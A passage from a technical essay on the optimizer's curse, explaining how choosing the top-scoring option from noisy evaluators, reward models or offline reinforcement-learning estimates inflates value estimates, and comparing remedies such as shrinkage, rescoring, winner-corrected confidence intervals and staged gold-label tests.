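Checking the top of the ranking and measuring a reward model's ordinary accuracy over all pairs of answers both predicted very well where a limit would help. Given one random case that benefited from a limit and one that didn't, the check assigned a higher risk to the case that benefited 98% of the time. Ordinary accuracy did so 97% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The failing reward models were poor throughout the ranking, ordering only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly. The simulations show that a good evaluator can also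 fail only at the top, but this collection contained no clear example.

A limit is trustworthy only within the range that investigators have tested. Suppose one option in 10,000 has an enormous error. With 32 options, such errors can change the average true value by at most 0.3% of its range, which no ordinary experiment would detect, yet they could dominate a search through 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a later downturn, so a curve that is still rising at 32 options could fall before it reaches 1,000.

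### Unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

The effect of unfamiliar options is especially clear in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns the values of actions from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try an action to check its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the mistakes a program makes when it estimates the value of an action unlike those in the record. Without similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that these errors add to the overestimation that taking the maximum already causes.

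Suppose the agent in the running example compares one familiar plan with one unfamiliar plan, and the repeatable error has a standard deviation of 6 points for the familiar plan and 18 for the unfamiliar one. If both kinds of plan have the same average true value, the agent chooses each kind half the time. On average, it overestimates its familiar choices by 8.0 points and its unfamiliar choices by 16.8. If investigators instead drew plans at random, they would find an average error of 5 points for both kinds.

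In practice, agents may choose unfamiliar actions much more than half the time. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in several datasets with the actions that had the highest learned values. The recorded actions averaged around 60% to 80% of the maximum possible size, while the highest-valued actions almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range, where no data constrained the estimates.

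These errors are repeatable, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they accumulate as each update builds on earlier estimates. A program that could act would eventually try an overrated action and learn from the poor result, but an offline program cannot. The record contains no outcomes for unfamiliar actions, so investigators have to carry them out or test them in a reliable simulator to measure the overestimation.

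## Which remedy does each pattern of results call for?

The right remedy depends on what causes the overestimation, and no single test can identify the cause. The table matches patterns of results with their likely causes. In the table, "accurate" means accurate on average.

| Random options | Comparing more options | Scoring the winner again | Other evaluators | New tasks | Likely cause | Remedy |
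|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Overestimation grows | Removes it | Don't repeat it | Little change | Occasion noise | Average several scores for each option, or shrink |
| Too high | No growth | No effect | May share it | Little change | Stable offset | Recalibrate |
| Accurate | Grows | No effect | Don't repeat it | Little change | Repeatable error of one evaluator | Add evaluators with different errors |
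| Accurate | Grows | No effect | Repeat it | Little change | Repeatable error that evaluators share | Get gold labels for the leading options |
| Too high | Grows | Removes part of it | Repeat part of it | Little change | A mixture | Recalibrate, and shrink with a reliability measured against gold labels |
| Accurate on familiar tasks only | Varies | Varies | Varies | Large change | Error that depends on the distribution | Get new labels; until then, search less or don't rely on the estimate |
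| Varies | Winner's true value falls | Varies | Varies | Varies | Misleading scores at the top of the ranking | Limit the number of options |

Mixtures are probably the most common case, and subtracting one test result from another gives the size of each part. In the running example, the 17.5 points for the best of sixteen plans consist of 5 from the offset, 4.5 from repeatable error and 8 from noise. Two other evaluators would give the same results for a random plan and for the best of sixteen, and only a second score would distinguish the three:

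| Errors present | Random plan | Best of 16 | Best of 16, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset and noise | 5.0 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Offset and repeatable error | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| All three (the running example) | 5.0 | 17.5 | 9.5 |

All three evaluators need the same 5-point recalibration. Repeated scoring would then correct the first, do nothing for the second and partly correct the third.

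Corrections measured on familiar tasks may be wrong for new ones. If the average offset rises from 5 points to 14, an agent that keeps subtracting 5 will still be 9 points too high on average. Investigators need labels for the new tasks to know how large a correction to make.

### How shrinkage works

Shrinkage starts from each plan's lead, which is its score minus the average score of its pool. The common offset raises both by the same amount, so it cancels. What remains is the plan's true lead plus the lead that it owes to its own errors. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by

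Cov(true lead, measured lead) / Var(measured lead) = s²/(s² + V) = λ

where s² is the variance of the true values and V is the combined variance of the repeatable error and the noise. The corrected estimate is therefore

shrunk estimate = pool average + λ · (estimate − pool average)

Suppose sixteen plans have an average score of 45 and the best scores 70, which is 25 points above the average and typical for the running example. A reliability of 0.5 halves that gap, so the shrunk estimate is 45 + 12.5, or 57.5. Subtracting the 5-point offset gives 52.5, the average true value of such a plan.

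The next table compares this correction with others for the best of sixteen plans.

| Correction | Remaining overestimation | True value of the choice above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Subtract the offset | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Shrink with the correct reliability, 0.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Shrink with 0.5 and subtract the offset | 0 | 12.5 |
| Shrink with 0.68, counting only noise as error | 9.5 | 12.5 |
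| Average very many scores for each plan before choosing | 10.5 | 15.1 |

The factor of 0.68 is the repeatability of the scores, which an investigator can calculate without gold labels. Using it leaves the same overestimation as using a second score, because both methods remove only the noise and still count the repeatable error as real value.

Averaging many scores for each plan before choosing leaves slightly more overestimation than rescoring the winner afterwards, because once the noise is gone, the agent selects more strongly for repeatable error as well as for true value. But averaging also leads the agent to choose plans worth 2.6 points more, which neither shrinkage nor rescoring the winner can do.

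A correction based on the whole pool is large enough even for the winner, which the agent picked for its high score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let r_i be the expected true value of option i given all the estimates, and let the agent pick the option k with the highest r. The estimates alone determine which option wins, so learning that k won adds no information. Its expected true value is still r_k, and the average disappointment is therefore zero. No other rule based on the same estimates does better on average, since none can pick an option with a higher r. Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction for the optimizer's curse.

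### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If every option has the same reliability, shrinkage multiplies all the leads by the same positive number. The options stay in the same order, so the same one wins, but the estimate of its value changes.

When options differ in error variance, the agent should shrink each score by its own factor, λ_i = s²/(s² + V_i) for option i. Suppose s² is 100 and a pool of plans averages 50 after subtracting the offset. A familiar plan scores 70 with an error variance of 100, and an unfamiliar plan scores 75 with an error variance of 300. Their reliabilities, λ_i, are 0.5 and 0.25, so the familiar plan's score shrinks to 60 and the unfamiliar plan's to about 56. The agent should choose the familiar plan, even though its original score was lower.

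However, shrinkage can also favor the more uncertain plan. If the familiar plan had scored 38 and the unfamiliar one 35, their shrunk estimates would be 44 and 46. The unfamiliar plan would rank higher because a low score from an unreliable evaluation is weak evidence that a plan is bad.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated how shrinkage affects the choice of a charity. The true effects of 30 charities had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. For 15 "grounded" charities, the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50, which gives a reliability of 0.8. For 15 "speculative" charities, the errors had a standard deviation of 200, which gives a reliability of 0.2. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Using raw estimates to choose between the top-rated charity of each kind gave the wrong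 answer about 70% of the time. Using shrunken estimates gave the wrong answer about 25% of the time and favored the grounded charity 90% of the time.

The two kinds of charity were equally good on average in this simulation. Titotal points out that the ratio of the two standard deviations determines the reliability. If speculative charities also varied four times as much in their true effects, both kinds would have the same reliability.

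### How to measure reliability, and where shrinkage fails

The most direct way to measure reliability is to label at least two random options from each decision and fit a line that predicts the difference in their labels from the difference in their scores. The slope of that line is λ. Random errors in the labels make the slope less precise but don't bias it if they are independent of the evaluator's errors. In the running example, labelling two plans from each of 100 decisions would give λ with a standard error of 0.05. An error of that size would change the correction for the best of sixteen plans by 1.25 points.

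Without gold labels, investigators can estimate the variance of the true gains by subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from the variance of the scores. *SAGE* (2026), a method in which agents search for better prompts, uses this approach. Its candidates had an average measured gain of 1.02%, an estimated standard deviation of true gains of 1.88% and a mean standard error of 3.05%. For a candidate measured with average precision, these figures give a reliability of about 0.28, so a measured gain of 6% would shrink toward the average, to about 2.4%. A standard error covers only errors that differ between measurements, so this method treats any repeatable error as a real gain.

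Hu and Tang tested whether a self-improvement loop could estimate reliability from its own logs. With 16 questions, the winning rewrites' leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. Reliability estimates from single runs were imprecise, with a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.21, so correcting the average lead is easier than correcting the lead from a single run.

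Shrinkage can also fail when its assumptions are wrong. A constant factor is right for normal distributions, but if errors have heavy tails, very high scores need stronger shrinkage than moderately high ones. If true values have heavy tails, an outstanding score is more likely to be real. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest, and that a small pool gives a poor estimate of how much true values vary. The zero-disappointment proof holds only if the agent's assumptions about true values match the process that generates them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which presents a method for online experiments, therefore tests it with wrong settings, heavy tails and hidden selection.

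Ben-Haim raises a more basic objection by asking where the probability distributions come from. His alternative does not need them. It requires a minimum acceptable value and a rough error scale for each option, and it picks the option that could tolerate the largest error, measured on that scale, before falling below the minimum:

robustness = (estimate − required value) / error scale

With a required value of 55, the familiar plan that scored 70 has a robustness of 15/10, or 1.5, and the unfamiliar plan that scored 75 has 20/17.3, or about 1.2. The familiar plan is therefore the safer choice. If the engineers needed at least 65 points, the unfamiliar plan would have the higher robustness, 0.58 to 0.50. The method is useful when there is no basis for estimating reliability, but it doesn't estimate a plan's likely value. It also can't detect an offset, which would make every plan look more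 robust.

### Choosing, acting and promising

An agent can use its estimates to decide which option to take, whether to act at all, and what result to promise. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the choice between options is unaffected. But the error does affect whether the best option seems worth carrying out, and any promised result will be too high by that amount.

Overestimation can be measured against the winner's own true value or against the best option's. Berman and colleagues point out that the difference between the two results is the regret, which is how much worse the winner is than the best option:

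(estimate − winner's true value) − (estimate − best true value) = regret

In the running example, the regret from choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen plans is 17.5 − 12.3 = 5.2 points. Correcting the estimate can reduce the 17.5-point overestimate to zero, but an agent that picks the same plan still loses 5.2 points compared with the best available plan. To reduce regret, the agent needs better information about the options, such as more scores or evaluators with different errors.

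The hardest of these decisions is whether to act at all when the action is irreversible. Suppose the sixteen plans with an average score of 45 all involve deleting an old database that nobody can restore. The highest score among the plans is 70, and the engineers know from experience that leaving the service alone is worth 55 points.

| Estimate used | Value of the best plan | Decision |
|---|---|---|
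| Raw score | 70 | Delete |
| Offset subtracted | 65 | Delete |
| Shrunk with 0.5 | 57.5 | Delete |
| Shrunk with 0.68, offset subtracted | 57 | Delete |
| Shrunk with 0.5, offset subtracted | 52.5 | Leave alone |

Only the full correction leads to the right decision. Every partial correction moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves it above 55.

The corrected estimate still has errors with a standard deviation of about 8.3 points, which combines the unknown part of the plan's lead, the variation in the offset and the error in the pool's average. There is therefore a 38% chance that deleting the database would be better than doing nothing. If the engineers first try the plan on a copy, and delete the original only if the trial gives a value above 55, they would gain 2.2 points per decision on average, before the cost of the trial. Deleting at once would lose 2.5 points on average.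 Since a deletion can't be undone, the agent keeps both options open only by waiting.

### Stricter bars

One response to disappointing results is to demand a higher score before acting. Eliasson and Fosgerau's propositions, described earlier, imply that this can lead to both better choices and larger overestimates. The next table shows the effect in the running example if the agent accepts any plan that scores far enough above its pool's average.

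| Required lead | Share of plans accepted | True value above the pool's average | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept all) | 100% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 24% | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 8% | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| 30 | 2% | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Plans that pass a higher bar usually have more true value, but their estimates are also more inflated by luck. Managers who judge the stricter rule by how far plans fall short of their estimates will therefore conclude that it made matters worse. They should instead compare the true values of the plans accepted under each rule, and shrink the estimates before promising anything.

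In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that the relative overestimation of significant effects grows as the study's power, its probability of getting a significant result, falls. They also proved that the usual confidence interval contains the true effect less often than it should when power is below 50%. Requiring stronger significance from the same data lowers the power, so a team that adopts a stricter test without collecting more data will have fewer false successes but larger overestimates of the effects that pass.

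### Confidence intervals for a winner

A promise usually needs a range as well as a single number. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes that the option wasn't chosen for its high estimate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops intervals that account for this selection without assuming anything about how true values vary.

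The conditional method accounts for the fact that an option wins only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's. It treats the winner's estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate, and finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of such draws. Suppose the winner scores 70, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If the runner-up scored 50, the corrected estimate is 69.7, because the winner would have won even with average luck. If the runner-up scored 68, the corrected estimate is about 37. When the winner's estimate is only just above the cut-off, the true value may be far below it, but how far is hard to determine, so the interval becomes very wide.

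A second method, projection, makes the interval wide enough to hold for all options at once. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that uses the conditional method but assumes the true value lies within a 99.5% projection interval, then allows for the small chance that it doesn't. This keeps the interval from becoming extremely wide when the leading options are close.

Conditional intervals cover the true value at least 95% of the time whichever option wins, while hybrid intervals guarantee this only on average over the options that might have won. Hybrid intervals could therefore do much worse when a badly measured plan wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that a conditional guarantee is needed to answer how large the effect is for the option that actually won. Andrews and colleagues prefer the hybrid unless someone specifically needs that guarantee,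 because conditional intervals can be very wide.

The difference was large in estimates of how much children gain from growing up in American neighbourhoods selected for high economic mobility. The gain was measured in percentile points of adult income rank, relative to neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of the 95% interval |
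|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Shrinkage did not solve the problem here. In simulations based on the same data, shrinkage that assumed normally distributed true values gave intervals that covered the truth between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region. Coverage was lower, on average, in regions where the normal distribution fitted badly.

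Andrews and colleagues' other example shows how such an analysis can rule out selection as the full explanation. JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for young people who had left high school, ran at 13 sites from 1985 to 1988. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The government tried to copy its programme at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by $1,135 (standard error $1,315).

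Selecting the best of 13 noisy results could have caused some of this disappointment. In simulations with realistic differences between sites, the winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, by a median of nearly $2,000. But in the real trial, San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Even after correction, the range of results expected at the new sites was entirely positive. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme's effect was different at the new sites, perhaps because they lacked San Jose's close links with local employers. They had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original data are lost, but their conclusion would change only if the errors were at least 1.72 times as large. In the terms used in the table at the start of this section, the distribution had changed, so neither shrinkage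 nor repeating the trial in San Jose could have predicted the result.

Shrinkage would probably have made a much larger correction to San Jose's estimate. The simulations imply that only a little over a quarter of the variance between the sites' estimates reflected real differences. If all the estimates had been equally precise, shrinkage would have removed most of San Jose's lead. That correction is right if true effects are normally distributed, but not if one site really was exceptional. Thirteen sites are too few to tell which is the case, but San Jose's success in a separate trial of training for single mothers is evidence that it was exceptional.

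All these intervals correct only for errors included in the standard error, which is their main limit for an agent's estimates. If investigators calculate the standard error from repeated scores by one evaluator, the interval describes that evaluator's average score for the plan, not the plan's true value. Investigators who have measured the repeatable error against gold labels can include it by using a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 8, and subtract the offset separately. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method also requires normal errors with variances and correlations that are known or can be estimated.

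### How the wrong remedy does harm

If the overestimation comes from ordinary noise, correcting the estimate removes it. Comparing fewer options is a poor remedy in that case because it also makes the agent's choices worse. It makes sense if the winner's true value falls as the number of options grows, or if the agent is working on unfamiliar tasks and nobody yet knows how large the errors are.

Holding back data also makes the agent's choice worse. Suppose the agent can get two scores for each of sixteen plans. If it chooses by one score and reports the winner's value from the other, it keeps the noise that influenced the choice out of the report. If it chooses by the average of both, its choice is worth 1.1 points more, and it can shrink the estimate afterwards. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations of JOBSTART, choosing a site with half the data lowered the average effect at the chosen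 site by $514, or more than a quarter. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that when two scores differ in accuracy, the agent must decide whether it needs the more accurate one for choosing or for reporting.

Some teams correct for the same error twice. Suppose the agent scores its best plan again, and the plan's average lead falls from 25 points to 17. If the agent then multiplies that lead by the usual 0.5 and subtracts the offset, it will underestimate the plan by 4 points, because the second score has already removed the noise. The correct factor for the second score is 12.5/17, or about 0.74. GiveWell, which rates charities, multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one trial with surprisingly large results. titotal argues that adding a separate correction for the optimizer's curse would penalise that lucky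 result twice. But titotal also doubts that GiveWell's close scrutiny of each charity is enough when some estimates remain much more uncertain than others.

Too much caution can do as much harm as too little. Suppose leaving the service alone were worth 45 points instead of 55. The best plan, whose corrected estimate is 52.5, would be the better choice 82% of the time. But its 95% interval runs from about 36 to 69, so an agent that acts only when the whole interval lies above 45 would do nothing and lose 7.5 points on average. This rule may make sense for an irreversible action if the agent can learn more by waiting, but not for a change the engineers could reverse the next day.

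Berman and colleagues found the same problem in simulated experiments that compared two treatments on 20 to 100 people. Corrections for bias made the estimates more variable, which can leave a manager unable to tell whether a new treatment beats the existing one. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid intervals were wider than necessary in these simulations and could have led managers to reject useful treatments. No correction was best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the treatment with the highest raw average. To predict its value, they recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are similar and the uncorrected estimate when the difference is large. Cross-fitting selects the winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

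### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no gold labels. The table assumes 100 decisions and labels that measure true value in points. With pass/fail labels, investigators would need many more decisions.

| Step | New gold labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Score each winner and one random option again | None | Noise, and any change in the evaluator |
| Label the random option from each decision | 100 | Offset |
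| Label each winner | Up to 100 | Total overestimation and, by subtraction, repeatable error |
| Have other evaluators score the labelled options | None, or a second set if the labels are noisy | Whether the evaluators share errors |
| Label the winners of smaller random subsets | Up to 100 for each N | Growth with N, and whether the winner's true value falls |
| Repeat the first three steps on each new kind of task | Up to 200 | Changes in the errors |

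Investigators can stop after the third step if the remaining error is too small to change any decision. They should skip to the last step if the agent is about to take irreversible actions on unfamiliar tasks, because corrections from familiar tasks may not apply.

The fourth step works because the other evaluators were not used to make the choice. In the running example, a second evaluator with the same offset but independent errors would overestimate the first evaluator's winners by 5 points. If the two evaluators shared half the variance of the repeatable error, the second would overestimate them by 7.2 points. A hundred decisions are too few to detect this 2.2-point difference reliably, but they are enough to detect an error that nearly all the evaluators share.

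The results sometimes conflict, and the conflict can itself identify a problem:

- If the winner's second score never changes but random options get different scores each time, the system may have stored the winner's score and reused it.
- If the growth curve's intercept differs from the offset measured on random options, the errors may not be normal or equally large for all options, so the curve isn't a straight line.
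- If random options look accurate but winners are far more overrated than the formula predicts, the pool may contain a few options with very large errors.
- If two sources of gold labels disagree about which options are better, investigators must decide which one measures the value they care about before they correct anything.

When a formula and a direct measurement disagree, investigators should rely on gold labels for options that the agent actually chose on its current tasks. These labels reveal errors that the formula leaves out, although they apply only to the current number of options and selection rule. If only a few such labels exist, the agent can keep taking reversible actions while investigators collect more, but it should postpone irreversible ones.

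Investigators should also check the chosen remedy on decisions that weren't used to fit it. After correction, the average error should be close to zero for both random options and winners. If it is close to zero only for the winners, they probably subtracted a constant when they should have shrunk the estimates. If it is close to zero only for the random options, they have corrected the offset but are still counting some of the winners' luck or repeatable error as real value.
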